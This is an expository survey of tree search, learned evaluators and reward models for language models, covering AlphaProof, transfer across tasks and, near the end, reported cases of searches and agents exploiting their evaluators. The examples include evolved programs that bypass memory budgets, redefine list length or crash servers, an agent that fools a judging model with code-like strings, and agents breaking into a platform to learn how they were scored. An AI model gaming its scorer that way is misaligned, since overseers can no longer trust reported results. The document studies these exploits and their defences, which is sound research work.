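In Lean, a proof is a formal object called a proof term, and a trusted core program, the kernel, checks that the term proves the stated theorem. People and models usually write tactics instead, which are short commands that change the list of goals still to prove. In a minimal example from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Lean displays the hypothesis a = b and the goal b = a. A tactic that swaps the two sides of the hypothesis proves the goal, and Lean builds the proof term and passes it to the kernel.

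Theorem proving in Lean suits tree search well. Each node is a list of goals, each branch is a tactic, and Lean immediately rejects tactics that do not apply. However, Lean does not indicate whether the remaining goals can be proved, so the search still has to estimate this.

AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, uses a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and predicts how many a proof will need from each state. The value of a state is minus that number. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search must prove all of them, and the value is that of the part that needs the most tactics. If the parts need three and five more tactics, the value is −5. This rewards the program for splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

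AlphaProof's value estimate is a learned evaluator and can be as wrong as any other, but it only decides where to search. If it underrates a good sequence of steps, AlphaProof may fail to find a proof. A high estimate can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof. In the tree searches for ordinary mathematics problems, a learned evaluator often also chose the final answer.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but this did not matter for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds reinforcement learning at test time. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again.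 The table shows the share of problems solved as the computation per problem increased, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Computation per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Olympiad problems without geometry | Putnam university competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
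| 500 days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

More computation always helped, apart from a drop of 0.2 points on the easiest benchmark, even though the model was training directly against the evaluator. With a learned evaluator, this kind of optimisation eventually lowers the true score. However, it took a 360-fold increase in computation, from two minutes to twelve hours, to add about 11 percentage points on each of the harder benchmarks.

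At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of extra training. Four of the five asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This is best-of-n with a nearly ideal evaluator, because a disproof conclusively rules out a wrong candidate. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

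Other provers use Lean's feedback differently. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes APOLLO, which takes a complete proof that Lean has rejected, uses the error messages to find the parts that fail, and repairs only those. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 write formal proofs mixed with explanations in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues report Putnam scores of 1.6% for Kimina-Prover and 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, far below AlphaProof's 27.9% at two minutes. The systems also differ in their training, so this gap does not measure the value of tree search.

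A proof checker of this kind leaves little for a search to exploit except the statement of the theorem. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so the false claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 can be proved in one line by taking x = 0. A person who forgot to require that x is not zero would get a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the intended theorem is hard to prove and the faulty version is easy, a search will very likely find the proof of the faulty version first. For the Olympiad, experts wrote the formal statements by hand. The results of *Verus-SpecGym* suggest that models are less reliable at this.

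The program around the kernel also has to be sound. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so AlphaProof's software rejects any tactic that relies on it. While testing a tactic, the software temporarily treats the other goals as proved, using an axiom that it hides from the model. The kernel then checks the finished proof.

AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof can also be used together. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find small sets that contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve could test a construction only for particular sizes of the space, so a high score did not prove that the construction worked for every size. Google's reasoning system Deep Think derived a general formula and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the argument involved elliptic curves and was too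 difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

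## Whether gains from search transfer to other tasks

The claim that gains from search transfer can mean three things. The first is that one search method helps on many kinds of task, given an evaluator for each. The evidence for this is good where answers are easy to check. The second is that an evaluator trained in one field chooses well among answers in another, for which the evidence is mixed. The third is that a model trained on the results of search does better without searching, perhaps even on tasks outside its training. The evidence for this third claim is thin.

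### One method on many tasks

Feng and colleagues ran their tree search on four tasks: school mathematics, the Game of 24, logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA benchmark, and replies to users' requests, scored by a given reward function. They fitted a new generator and value model to each task. The table compares their AlphaZero-style search with independent samples judged by an outcome reward model. The search generated slightly more text than sampling on school mathematics and needed less computation on the other tasks.

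| Task | Single answer | Independent samples | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.4% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 50.6% | 63.3% |
| Logic puzzles | 48.8% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Replies (average reward) | 0.39 | 1.59 | 2.22 |

The same method therefore did no better than sampling on one task and much better on three. On the replies task, three simpler tree searches scored −1.30, worse than not searching. Every token in that task was a branching point, so the tree was very deep. The simpler searches followed the value model's estimates greedily and never revised them using what came later. The benefit of evolutionary search also depended on the task, with a large advantage over sampling only on the Heilbronn problem.

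The evaluator usually has to change with the task. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) applies the same search rule to mathematics and programming. The rule is to search first over plans for the next step, then over ways to carry out the chosen plan. In mathematics, trained reward models score both. In programming, a trained model ranks the plans, but the code is scored by the share of visible tests it passes. The researchers started from a program search that also used a language model as a critic, but dropped the critic because it added little. The paper reports higher accuracy in both fields, but only the search rule carried over between them.

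Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested more widely, using nine models and eight benchmarks. Two benchmarks were mathematical, and one, GPQA, consisted of graduate-level science questions. The others involved mazes, spatial relations, meeting scheduling and two classic hard problems in computing, 3SAT and the travelling salesman problem. In 3SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. In the travelling salesman problem, it must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Five of the nine models had training in long reasoning.

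Long reasoning helped on every benchmark, but very unevenly. On 3SAT, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length, scored 12.9%. In the mazes, o1 and o3-mini reached about 80%, but the other reasoning models did worse than the ordinary model Llama 3.1 405B. On GPQA, every reasoning model scored more than 25 percentage points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology, even though they wrote more on the chemistry questions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the unevenness is a more useful finding than the accuracies, which are out of date.

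Balachandran and colleagues also calculated each model's accuracy if a perfect selector chose among its answers, so that a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o's accuracy on an easy set of travelling salesman problems rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. On a hard set it did not improve significantly. A selector can only choose among the routes the model writes, and the number of possible round trips grows from 60 with six cities, the fewest in the benchmark, to about 240 million with 13, the most.

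A selector that always picks the best of a model's attempts is easy to build when the task is to find the shortest route. It adds up the length of each of 256 routes and takes the shortest, without having to prove that no shorter route exists, which is hard. Proposed 3SAT solutions are just as easy to check, but answers to competition mathematics problems are not. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but only when the selector had access to the correct answers.

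The perfect-selector figures are also misleading on multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing often includes the right answer. GPQA questions have four options, so five blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. With five attempts and a perfect selector, GPT-4o scored about 74%, within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's single-answer score of about 78%. This small gap is therefore weak evidence for the paper's inference that simple training on whole answers could have produced much of the progress made by reasoning models.

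### What real selectors achieve

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, measured how much of this potential a selector can realise without an answer key or a trained reward model. Their selector uses the generator's own confidence, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities p, −Σ p log p, which is low when one continuation dominates. The entropy is 0.33 nats for two options at 90% and 10%, and 0.69 nats for two equally likely options. The selector takes the median entropy over the last part of each answer and returns the answer with the lowest median. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

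| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Solved at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |

Both selectors scored far below the last column, although guessing inflates the GPQA figure. Voting was much better on the AIME and confidence was better on the other three benchmarks, so a developer who had tested only on the AIME would have picked the worse method for programming.

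They also tried tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of work or is subjective. In one, the model wrote a computer-aided design program from an image, and the score was the overlap between the resulting shape and the target. On designs unlike its training data, choosing the most confident of up to 128 attempts raised the average overlap from 0.41 to 0.45. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised it to 0.83. On clinical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, where a good reply must cover many points in an expert's marking scheme and a model can be confident in an incomplete one, choosing the most confident reply lowered the score by 1.5%.

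A method that used confidence during generation worked better. Every 128 tokens, it can drop uncertain partial answers and copy confident ones. With 16 answers in progress, it raised the clinical score 8.7% above that of an average single reply. On the hardest quarter of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, it raised single-answer accuracy by 6.1 points on average, though that quarter contains only seven or eight problems a year. A third method raised scores on complex clinical replies by 26.5%. It steered the generator with a copy of the model that had the marking scheme in its prompt, and a judge then used the same scheme to grade the replies. Ordinary users have no marking scheme, so this result is weak evidence of what search would do for them. The judge was a language model, so Giannone and colleagues measured all the clinical gains with a learned evaluator.

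### Evaluators outside mathematics

Most research on learned evaluators has used mathematics, where process reward models, which score each step, have a good reputation. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether that reputation holds in other domains. They compared discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models. The discriminative version reads a solution and outputs a score, which for the process model is the score of the weakest step. The generative version writes a check of the solution, then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several written checks.

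In mathematics, the process model did better than the outcome model among discriminative evaluators, as in earlier work, but slightly worse among generative ones. The researchers then trained all four evaluators on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology, and had them choose among solutions by five different generators. On these questions, the discriminative outcome and process models did about equally well. The generative process model fell behind, and the generative outcome model was best overall, with no notable weakness in any subject.

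Every evaluator in that comparison had trained on all 14 subjects, so the comparison tests breadth more than transfer. Two further experiments test transfer more directly. In the first, the researchers used the same evaluators, without retraining, to choose among answers to GPQA and to medical and legal exams. The generative outcome model was best on GPQA. On the two exams, it did better than the generative process model with answers from one generator and about equally well with answers from the other. In the second experiment, the researchers trained and tested evaluators on one subject at a time. The discriminative models did much worse than their counterparts trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative models did only slightly worse. Data from other subjects therefore helped the discriminative models, though part of the benefit may come from having more data.

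The generative outcome model, the robust evaluator, is also the slowest. It took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the discriminative models, which took 0.0005 seconds. The accuracy figures don't account for this difference.

#### Errors that accumulate over long solutions

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons why process models are weak outside mathematics. One is that every extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a process model wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time, its errors are independent, and one rejected step is enough to mark a solution down. It then marks down 18% of sound ten-step solutions (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% of sound fifty-step solutions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

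These figures overstate the damage to best-of-n, which needs only one correct solution to keep a high score. If eight of the candidates are correct and fifty steps long, the chance that the model marks down all eight is 0.64⁸, or about 3%. The damage is greater when few candidates are correct, or when a short wrong solution competes with a long correct one.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a process model's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least linearly with the number of steps, while an outcome model's stays below a fixed limit. Part of this difference comes from the assumptions, which restrict the variance of the outcome model's error. The measurements only partly support the theory. Across subjects, the generative process model's advantage over majority voting tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61), but the discriminative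 process model's advantage had almost no correlation with solution length (−0.06).

Process models also have trouble with solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. Process models judged these solutions especially badly, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This is a fault if the user needs only the answer, but not necessarily if the user needs a valid argument.

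#### Noisy labels

The other reason is the quality of the training labels. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the steps in the 14-subject data. To see how much labelling errors matter, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in a mathematics dataset. The discriminative process model was very sensitive to these errors but the generative process model was not, so the generative model's poor results on the 14 subjects need another explanation.

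The researchers suggest that the filter used to prepare the generative process model's training data removed most long solutions. The filter kept a written check only if the check's verdict matched the label at every step up to the first error. If a checker agrees with each label 95% of the time, independently, a ten-step solution passes 60% of the time and a fifty-step solution 8% of the time. The model therefore trained mainly on short solutions and then had to judge long ones. Its results were worst in the subjects where this mismatch in length was greatest. Better labels and a looser filter did not help much, but neither substantially reduced the mismatch, so the explanation remains plausible but untested.

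### Studies that do find transfer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained two process reward models from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one on mathematics and the other on programming, and used each to choose among programs generated by three models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with eight candidates.

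| Benchmark | Single program | Majority vote | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| MBPP+ | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 49.0% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |

The evaluator trained on mathematics beat majority voting in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three generators and four benchmarks. It also beat the evaluator trained on code in eight and tied with it in two. Surprisingly, the code specialist did worse, perhaps because of its training data. The mathematics data drew partly on human labels, and a filter kept only steps on which several models agreed. For code, language models wrote and labelled the solutions. The comparison may therefore show that good mathematics labels train a better evaluator than poor code labels. Qwen2.5 had also learned to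 program before either evaluator's training began, and the study does not report how well it would have chosen solutions without evaluator training.

Chen and colleagues think the evaluator recognises general patterns of reasoning. The mathematics and code answers it chose resembled each other more than unselected answers did, by a measure based on the network's internal activity. It also gave higher scores to answers in which the model reconsidered earlier steps. This preference could well carry over between fields, but it could also lead the evaluator to choose wrong answers, because a model can reconsider its steps and still be wrong.

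Transfer is much weaker from mathematics to subjects that do not resemble it. *ContextPRM* (2025) compares several evaluators in nine MMLU-Pro subjects far from mathematics, such as law, history and philosophy. Each evaluator scores the solutions, and a vote weighted by those scores picks the answer. Evaluators focused on mathematics improved on plain majority voting by only 0.5%, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM, an earlier process model trained on many subjects, and 6.5% for ContextPRM.

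ContextPRM scores whether each step follows from the one before it, using only the question and those two steps. Its developers reused VersaPRM's training solutions but had a language model relabel them by this standard. The new labels placed the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions, and marked an error in a quarter of those that the old labels marked entirely correct. The new labels or the new training method alone improved on VersaPRM by only about 0.5% in the nine subjects, so most of the gain required both. In mathematics, *ContextPRM* reports a result 2.2% below VersaPRM's, so gaining breadth may require giving up some accuracy in the original field.

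In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Chi and Wang tried to avoid label noise altogether by constructing wrong solutions whose first error is known. They started from a chain of symbolic logic that a prover had checked, changed one step and recomputed the later steps from the false conclusion. For most kinds of error, the prover also confirmed that the altered step did not follow from the earlier ones. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on these chains, rewritten in ordinary language. Its F1 score for finding errors in ProcessBench's mathematics solutions rose from 4.1 out of 100 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The rise suggests some transfer from logic to mathematics, but 19.2 is too low for practical use.

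Transfer in the opposite direction looks stronger in the same paper. When Qwen2.5-7B chose among eight of its own answers to logic problems, it averaged 56.7% across seven benchmarks. The evaluator that Chi and Wang trained on logic chains reached 61.5%, and a version of Qwen adapted to mathematics reached 61.0%.

#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different baselines. Lee and colleagues compared process models with outcome models, while Chen and colleagues compared them with majority voting and another process model. Both papers can be right, because a process model trained on mathematics can outperform majority voting among programs and still do worse than a generative outcome model.

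Transfer also depends on the fields involved. Mathematics, programming and formal logic all proceed by explicit steps whose validity can be checked, whereas an answer in law or history may depend on a fact that checking the logic cannot supply. This would explain why evaluators trained on mathematics helped with code and logic but added only 0.5% in the nine distant subjects.

Chi and Wang's paper also measures the two directions of transfer differently. To choose well among eight answers, an evaluator only has to score some correct answer above the wrong ones. ProcessBench's F1 score is more demanding because the evaluator must find the exact step where a solution first goes wrong. Part of the contrast between the two directions may therefore come from the measures rather than the fields.

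A direct test would be to train all four of Lee and colleagues' evaluators on mathematics alone, then have them choose among the same programs and legal answers. Like the cross-field results above, this test would cover only complete solutions. Guiding a tree search in a new field is probably harder, because it depends on scoring individual steps, which Cinquin and colleagues found to be less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

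### Training on what the search finds

AlphaZero uses search to teach the network that guides it. The search usually arrives at a better move than the network first suggested. Training then makes the network's suggestions more like the search's choice and its value estimates more like the final result of the game. The next search starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats. The target for each move depends on its share of visits,

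N(move)^(1/τ) / Σ N(other moves and this one)^(1/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the target favours the most visited move. If three moves have 60, 30 and 10 visits, the targets are 60%, 30% and 10% with τ = 1, and about 78%, 20% and 2% with τ = 0.5.

Feng and colleagues adapted this loop to language models. They ran their tree search on the training problems, trained the generator to imitate the solutions it found, and retrained the value model and the outcome reward model on the new data. After one round, the generator's accuracy on GSM8K without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Search with the original models had reached 51.9%, so imitation produced about 60% of the gain that search did. Search with all the retrained models reached 56.5%.

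The gain from training does not show that the tree was necessary. Feng and colleagues also trained a generator on correct independent samples, and it reached 47.5%. The difference of 0.4 points is about five of the 1,300 test problems. The tree mattered more on the replies to users, where training on its outputs raised the average reward without search from 0.39 to 1.87, and training on the best independent samples raised it to 1.16. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 2.53, but it ran for many rounds. These rewards are proxy scores, so the true gains may be smaller.

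#### Tree search during reinforcement learning

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, built tree search into reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through 3,000 steps of such training and was improving only slowly. The method works as follows:

1. Select the problems that the model failed in all four trial attempts.
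2. Build a tree of solution steps for each, with up to 256 tokens per step and eight candidate continuations at a time, and check the final answers against the known ones.
3. If no answer is correct, choose the wrong solution in which the model was most confident.
4. Pass the result, +1 or −1, back along the path, with less weight for earlier steps. In a correct solution of 20 steps, the fifth step gains 0.25 and the fifteenth 0.75. Once a step has been part of a correct solution, later failures do not lower its value.
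5. Make steps more probable if their value is above the tree's average result, and less probable if it is below.

The program also stores correct solutions, so it does not have to search again for problems it has already solved. During testing, the model answers without search. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 62.95%, up from 61.70%.

DeepSearch reached 62.95% after 330 GPU-hours, about 1.2 percentage points higher than the 61.78% that ordinary training reached after 326. This comparison is fairer than the one Wu and colleagues emphasise, in which DeepSearch used 5.7 times less computation than the longest run of ordinary training, which reached 62.02%. Ordinary training had levelled off long before the end of that run, so the ratio overstates DeepSearch's advantage.

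Adding tree search alone lowered average accuracy to 60.27%. A better rule for passing results back up the tree and simpler step rewards together added 1.1 points, and reaching the final figure took several more changes. Learning from a random wrong solution instead of the most confident one would have left the result at 62.09%. The paper reports all these variants on the same six benchmarks as the final result. If the researchers also used those scores to choose among the variants, the final figure is probably a little too high.

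#### Tasks outside the training

AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so its skill at Go doesn't show whether learning from search carries over to chess. The language-model experiments have a similar limitation. Feng and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained on, and the six benchmarks in *DeepSearch* are all mathematical. Gains on those benchmarks could reflect better reasoning in general or a narrower skill at competition problems.

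The reasoning models in Balachandran and colleagues' study provide indirect evidence. Developers trained such models largely on problems with checkable answers, and several also did well at scheduling meetings. o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 satisfied every constraint in at least 80% of cases, while GPT-4o and other ordinary models did so in less than half. However, o3-mini, the best model on 3SAT, was no better than GPT-4o at some of the simpler scheduling constraints. The developers have not published all their training data, so it is uncertain which of these tasks were new to the models. They also used sampled solutions in training, which need not have come from a tree search.

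Performance can drop even on new problems of a familiar kind. All five reasoning models scored 7% to 30% lower on the 2025 AIME than on the contests from 1983 to 2024. The 2025 contest may have been harder, or the models may have seen some of the older problems during training.

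## Reports of searches that exploited their evaluators

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to measure an evaluator's errors. Exploits also turn up in ordinary work, when someone runs a search to get a better program and finds that the high score doesn't reflect one. Researchers seldom document such incidents formally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including exploits and real discoveries, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen were new, and the rest came from interviews and publications. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave.

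Dharna and colleagues distinguish two sources of exploits. The first is a flawed score, where a system can satisfy the scoring rules without serving their purpose, and the developers must change what they reward. The second is a bug or omission in the surrounding software that lets the system avoid the task even though the score is reasonable, and the developers must repair the software. The boundary is fuzzy because the score and the software together define the task.

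### A cache policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token in a cache, which for long prompts can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to find a policy for discarding most of this cache with little loss of accuracy. Each candidate policy had to rank the tokens and return the positions of the top k, where k was the memory budget. The evaluator then measured how well the model performed on a set of long-context tasks with only those tokens in the cache.

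In two of four runs with different search settings, the best policy scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. The researchers inspected these two policies and found that both kept every token. The original code moved the best k positions to the end of the list and then removed the rest, but an edit had deleted the five characters that removed them. The evaluator accepted any list without checking its length against the budget.

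The researchers restored the missing characters and made the evaluator check the length. An output that breaks the rule now counts as invalid and receives no quality score. They retested the two repaired policies while discarding 88% of the cache, slightly more than the 83% used in the search. The policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the best existing method's 70.6. The paper's recommended policy, which came from another run, scored 84.6.

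The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 edits, where the length check was evidently not in force. This time, the function that selects the tokens lay outside the part of the program the model was supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the boundary, but OpenEvolve did not enforce it or mention it in its standard prompt. At edit 1,073, the best program used the same three signals as the recommended policy and scored 90.7, against 91.2 for that policy. At edit 1,264, a program that used the exploit, leaving out the cut, scored 95.6 and replaced it. The researchers had to discard the final program and report the earlier one.

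### Redefined lengths, crashed servers and impossible scores

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. This exploit works even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function. In Python, measuring an object's length runs code that belongs to the object, so a program that defines its own type of list can return any length to the scorer. The paper does not say which problem this was or how the mathematician repaired the scorer. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them would block this exploit.

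In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts with which they tested a system for detecting misuse. Their evaluator counted a missing response from the model as a success, so some early runs moved towards prompts that crashed the servers. The researchers mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure.

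The same team met a subtler problem when it used AlphaEvolve to design the detectors. A detector's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so some designs scored well by luck. This is the regressional error in Garrabrant's taxonomy, and reading the code would not reveal it, because a lucky design contains no trick. The researchers believe that a large early improvement in the search came from this randomness. The final designs also improved less on test data than in the search, although they still closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible performance. The team reduced the noise by training each design several times.

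Some false scores are obvious. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports runs of the evolutionary system Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex and no check for exploits, the best reported scores were above ten billion. The score is the sum of the circles' radii, which cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's. The researchers could therefore safely discard every score above 3, but a false score of 2.65 would have passed this filter and looked like a new record. They do not explain how the programs obtained the impossible scores.

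### A judging model overwhelmed by code

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built at Meta, in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. The evaluator checks each action that changes something against a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of a message.

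The researchers also used this evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning. In tasks where the agent only has to find some information, the only action that counts is the message giving the user the answer, so success depended heavily on the judging model. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings that resembled code, which the judge failed to grade correctly. When asked which contact the user had the most events with, the agent sent a long, convoluted set of conditional instructions that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it.

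The researchers added a task-independent check on the style of the message. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones. In a separate test, the evaluator agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of those it accepted were correct. But these attempts came from agents built on various existing models, so the figures do not measure how well the evaluator would judge an agent trained to satisfy it. The researchers had also tested the evaluator on reference solutions altered in known ways, and they note that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

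Because the agent learned this exploit in training, it could go on using it on similar tasks.

### How an exploit spreads

In most of these cases, the designers assumed a condition that holds for ordinary outputs, such as that a policy respects its budget, a list has its usual length, or a server responds. Testing the evaluator on a few ordinary programs would not have revealed the problem, because those programs would have met the condition. A search generates thousands of programs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can exploit the evaluator if even one program gets a higher score by breaking the condition.

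Under Vesper's settings, an exploit can then spread quickly. The system divides its pool into five islands, each with at most five programs. For 70% of new programs, it chooses the parent from the top fifth of an island, which on a full island is the single highest-scoring program. An exploit that ranks first on a full island therefore becomes the parent of about 70% of the programs that follow on that island. After every 50 programs, the system also copies top programs to neighbouring islands. No valid packing can displace an exploit that scores ten billion. In the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, a single trick also came to occupy all the top places.

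### Accidental and deliberate exploits

The cache exploit did not require the model to search for weaknesses. If one edit in a thousand deletes the cut, a run of 1,500 edits has a 78% chance of producing at least one program without it. Selection will then favour that program, because keeping the whole cache scores higher than any policy that respects the budget. In the longer run, a version of Qwen3.5 with its reasoning switched off proposed the edits.

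A coding agent can also look directly for weaknesses in its evaluator. Vesper's agents can read files, run the evaluation and revise their programs before submitting them, and the evaluation code is in the same repository as the program they are improving. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report the agents' reasoning, so it is unclear how many exploits were deliberate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the research organisation METR studied agents that had broken into the Hugging Face platform during an OpenAI evaluation. It found that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

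The difference matters when developers repair an evaluator. A length check is enough to stop programs that return too many tokens by accident, but an agent trying to raise its score may look for a way to bypass it.

The risk of exploits may also affect the choice of model. Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger reasoning models, which they expect to be more likely to respect a limit that the software does not enforce. Ishibashi and colleagues found more suspected exploits with the stronger of their two models. Both could be right, since a more capable model may make fewer careless edits but also be better at finding flaws in a scorer. The evidence is thin, because Poudel and colleagues state only an expectation, and Ishibashi and colleagues' finding comes from one task with two runs per condition.

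### Attempts to prevent exploits

#### A second agent that inspects programs

In Vesper, a second agent can read each scored program and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The system does not use flagged programs as parents. The table shows results for circle packing, with the same token budget in every condition. The first figure in each pair is for agents that could not consult a database of earlier attempts, and the second is for agents that could.

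| Model and inspection | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex, inspected | 338 / 568 | 7.8% / 16.6% | 2.63599 / 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex, not inspected | 452 / 742 | – | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini, inspected | 101 / 87 | 0% / 0% | 2.62721 / 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini, not inspected | 110 / 90 | – | 2.63586 / 2.63598 |

The paper says that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its figures do not support this. After the researchers removed the impossible scores, the best result without inspection matched or beat the best result with it in every comparison. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The clearest benefit of inspection was that the best reported scores were believable without later filtering.

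Circle packing may be a poor test of this method. The stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 4 million of its 40 million tokens, so exploits that appeared later could do little damage to the best result. Inspection might help more on a task where progress continues throughout the run.

The flagged percentages are also uncertain estimates of how often exploits occurred. The paper does not report how many flags were correct, and the inspector was always the weaker model, which may have missed subtle exploits. The 0% for the weaker model is plausible, though, because its uninspected runs produced no impossible scores either.

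An inspector can also be too strict, because one that rejects everything that looks wrong would reject some discoveries. Dharna and colleagues include an account by David Silver of DeepMind, who says that when AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake.

#### Criticising the scorer before the run

The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes an agent that criticises the scorer before a search begins. The agent's prompt describes exploits the developers had already encountered. Users can also run the scorer on a sample program and see the result. Users found the critic helpful, and the researchers describe it as effective at spotting common exploits. However, the researchers did not compare experiments with and without it, and they acknowledge that evidence for tools of this kind is limited.

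Exploits remained common once the searches were running. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians typically ran short experiments first, correcting the scorer and restarting before committing to a search of several days. They looked at the mathematical objects the programs had produced, often as pictures, and at how the scores had changed. They seldom read the programs themselves, which could be more than 1,000 lines long.

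#### Stricter scoring

A scorer can also rule out whole classes of exploits. Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements in which many points lie on many lines. A computer using rounded numbers cannot tell whether a point lies exactly on a line or just beside it, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which can be tested exactly. This also excluded some legitimate arrangements that cannot be drawn on a whole-number grid. In another problem, they gave the worst possible score to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points nearly in a line.

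For the cache search, Poudel and colleagues propose making OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted region, a change they estimate would take about ten lines of code. They also propose stating the rule in the prompt and having the evaluator detect outputs that keep everything.

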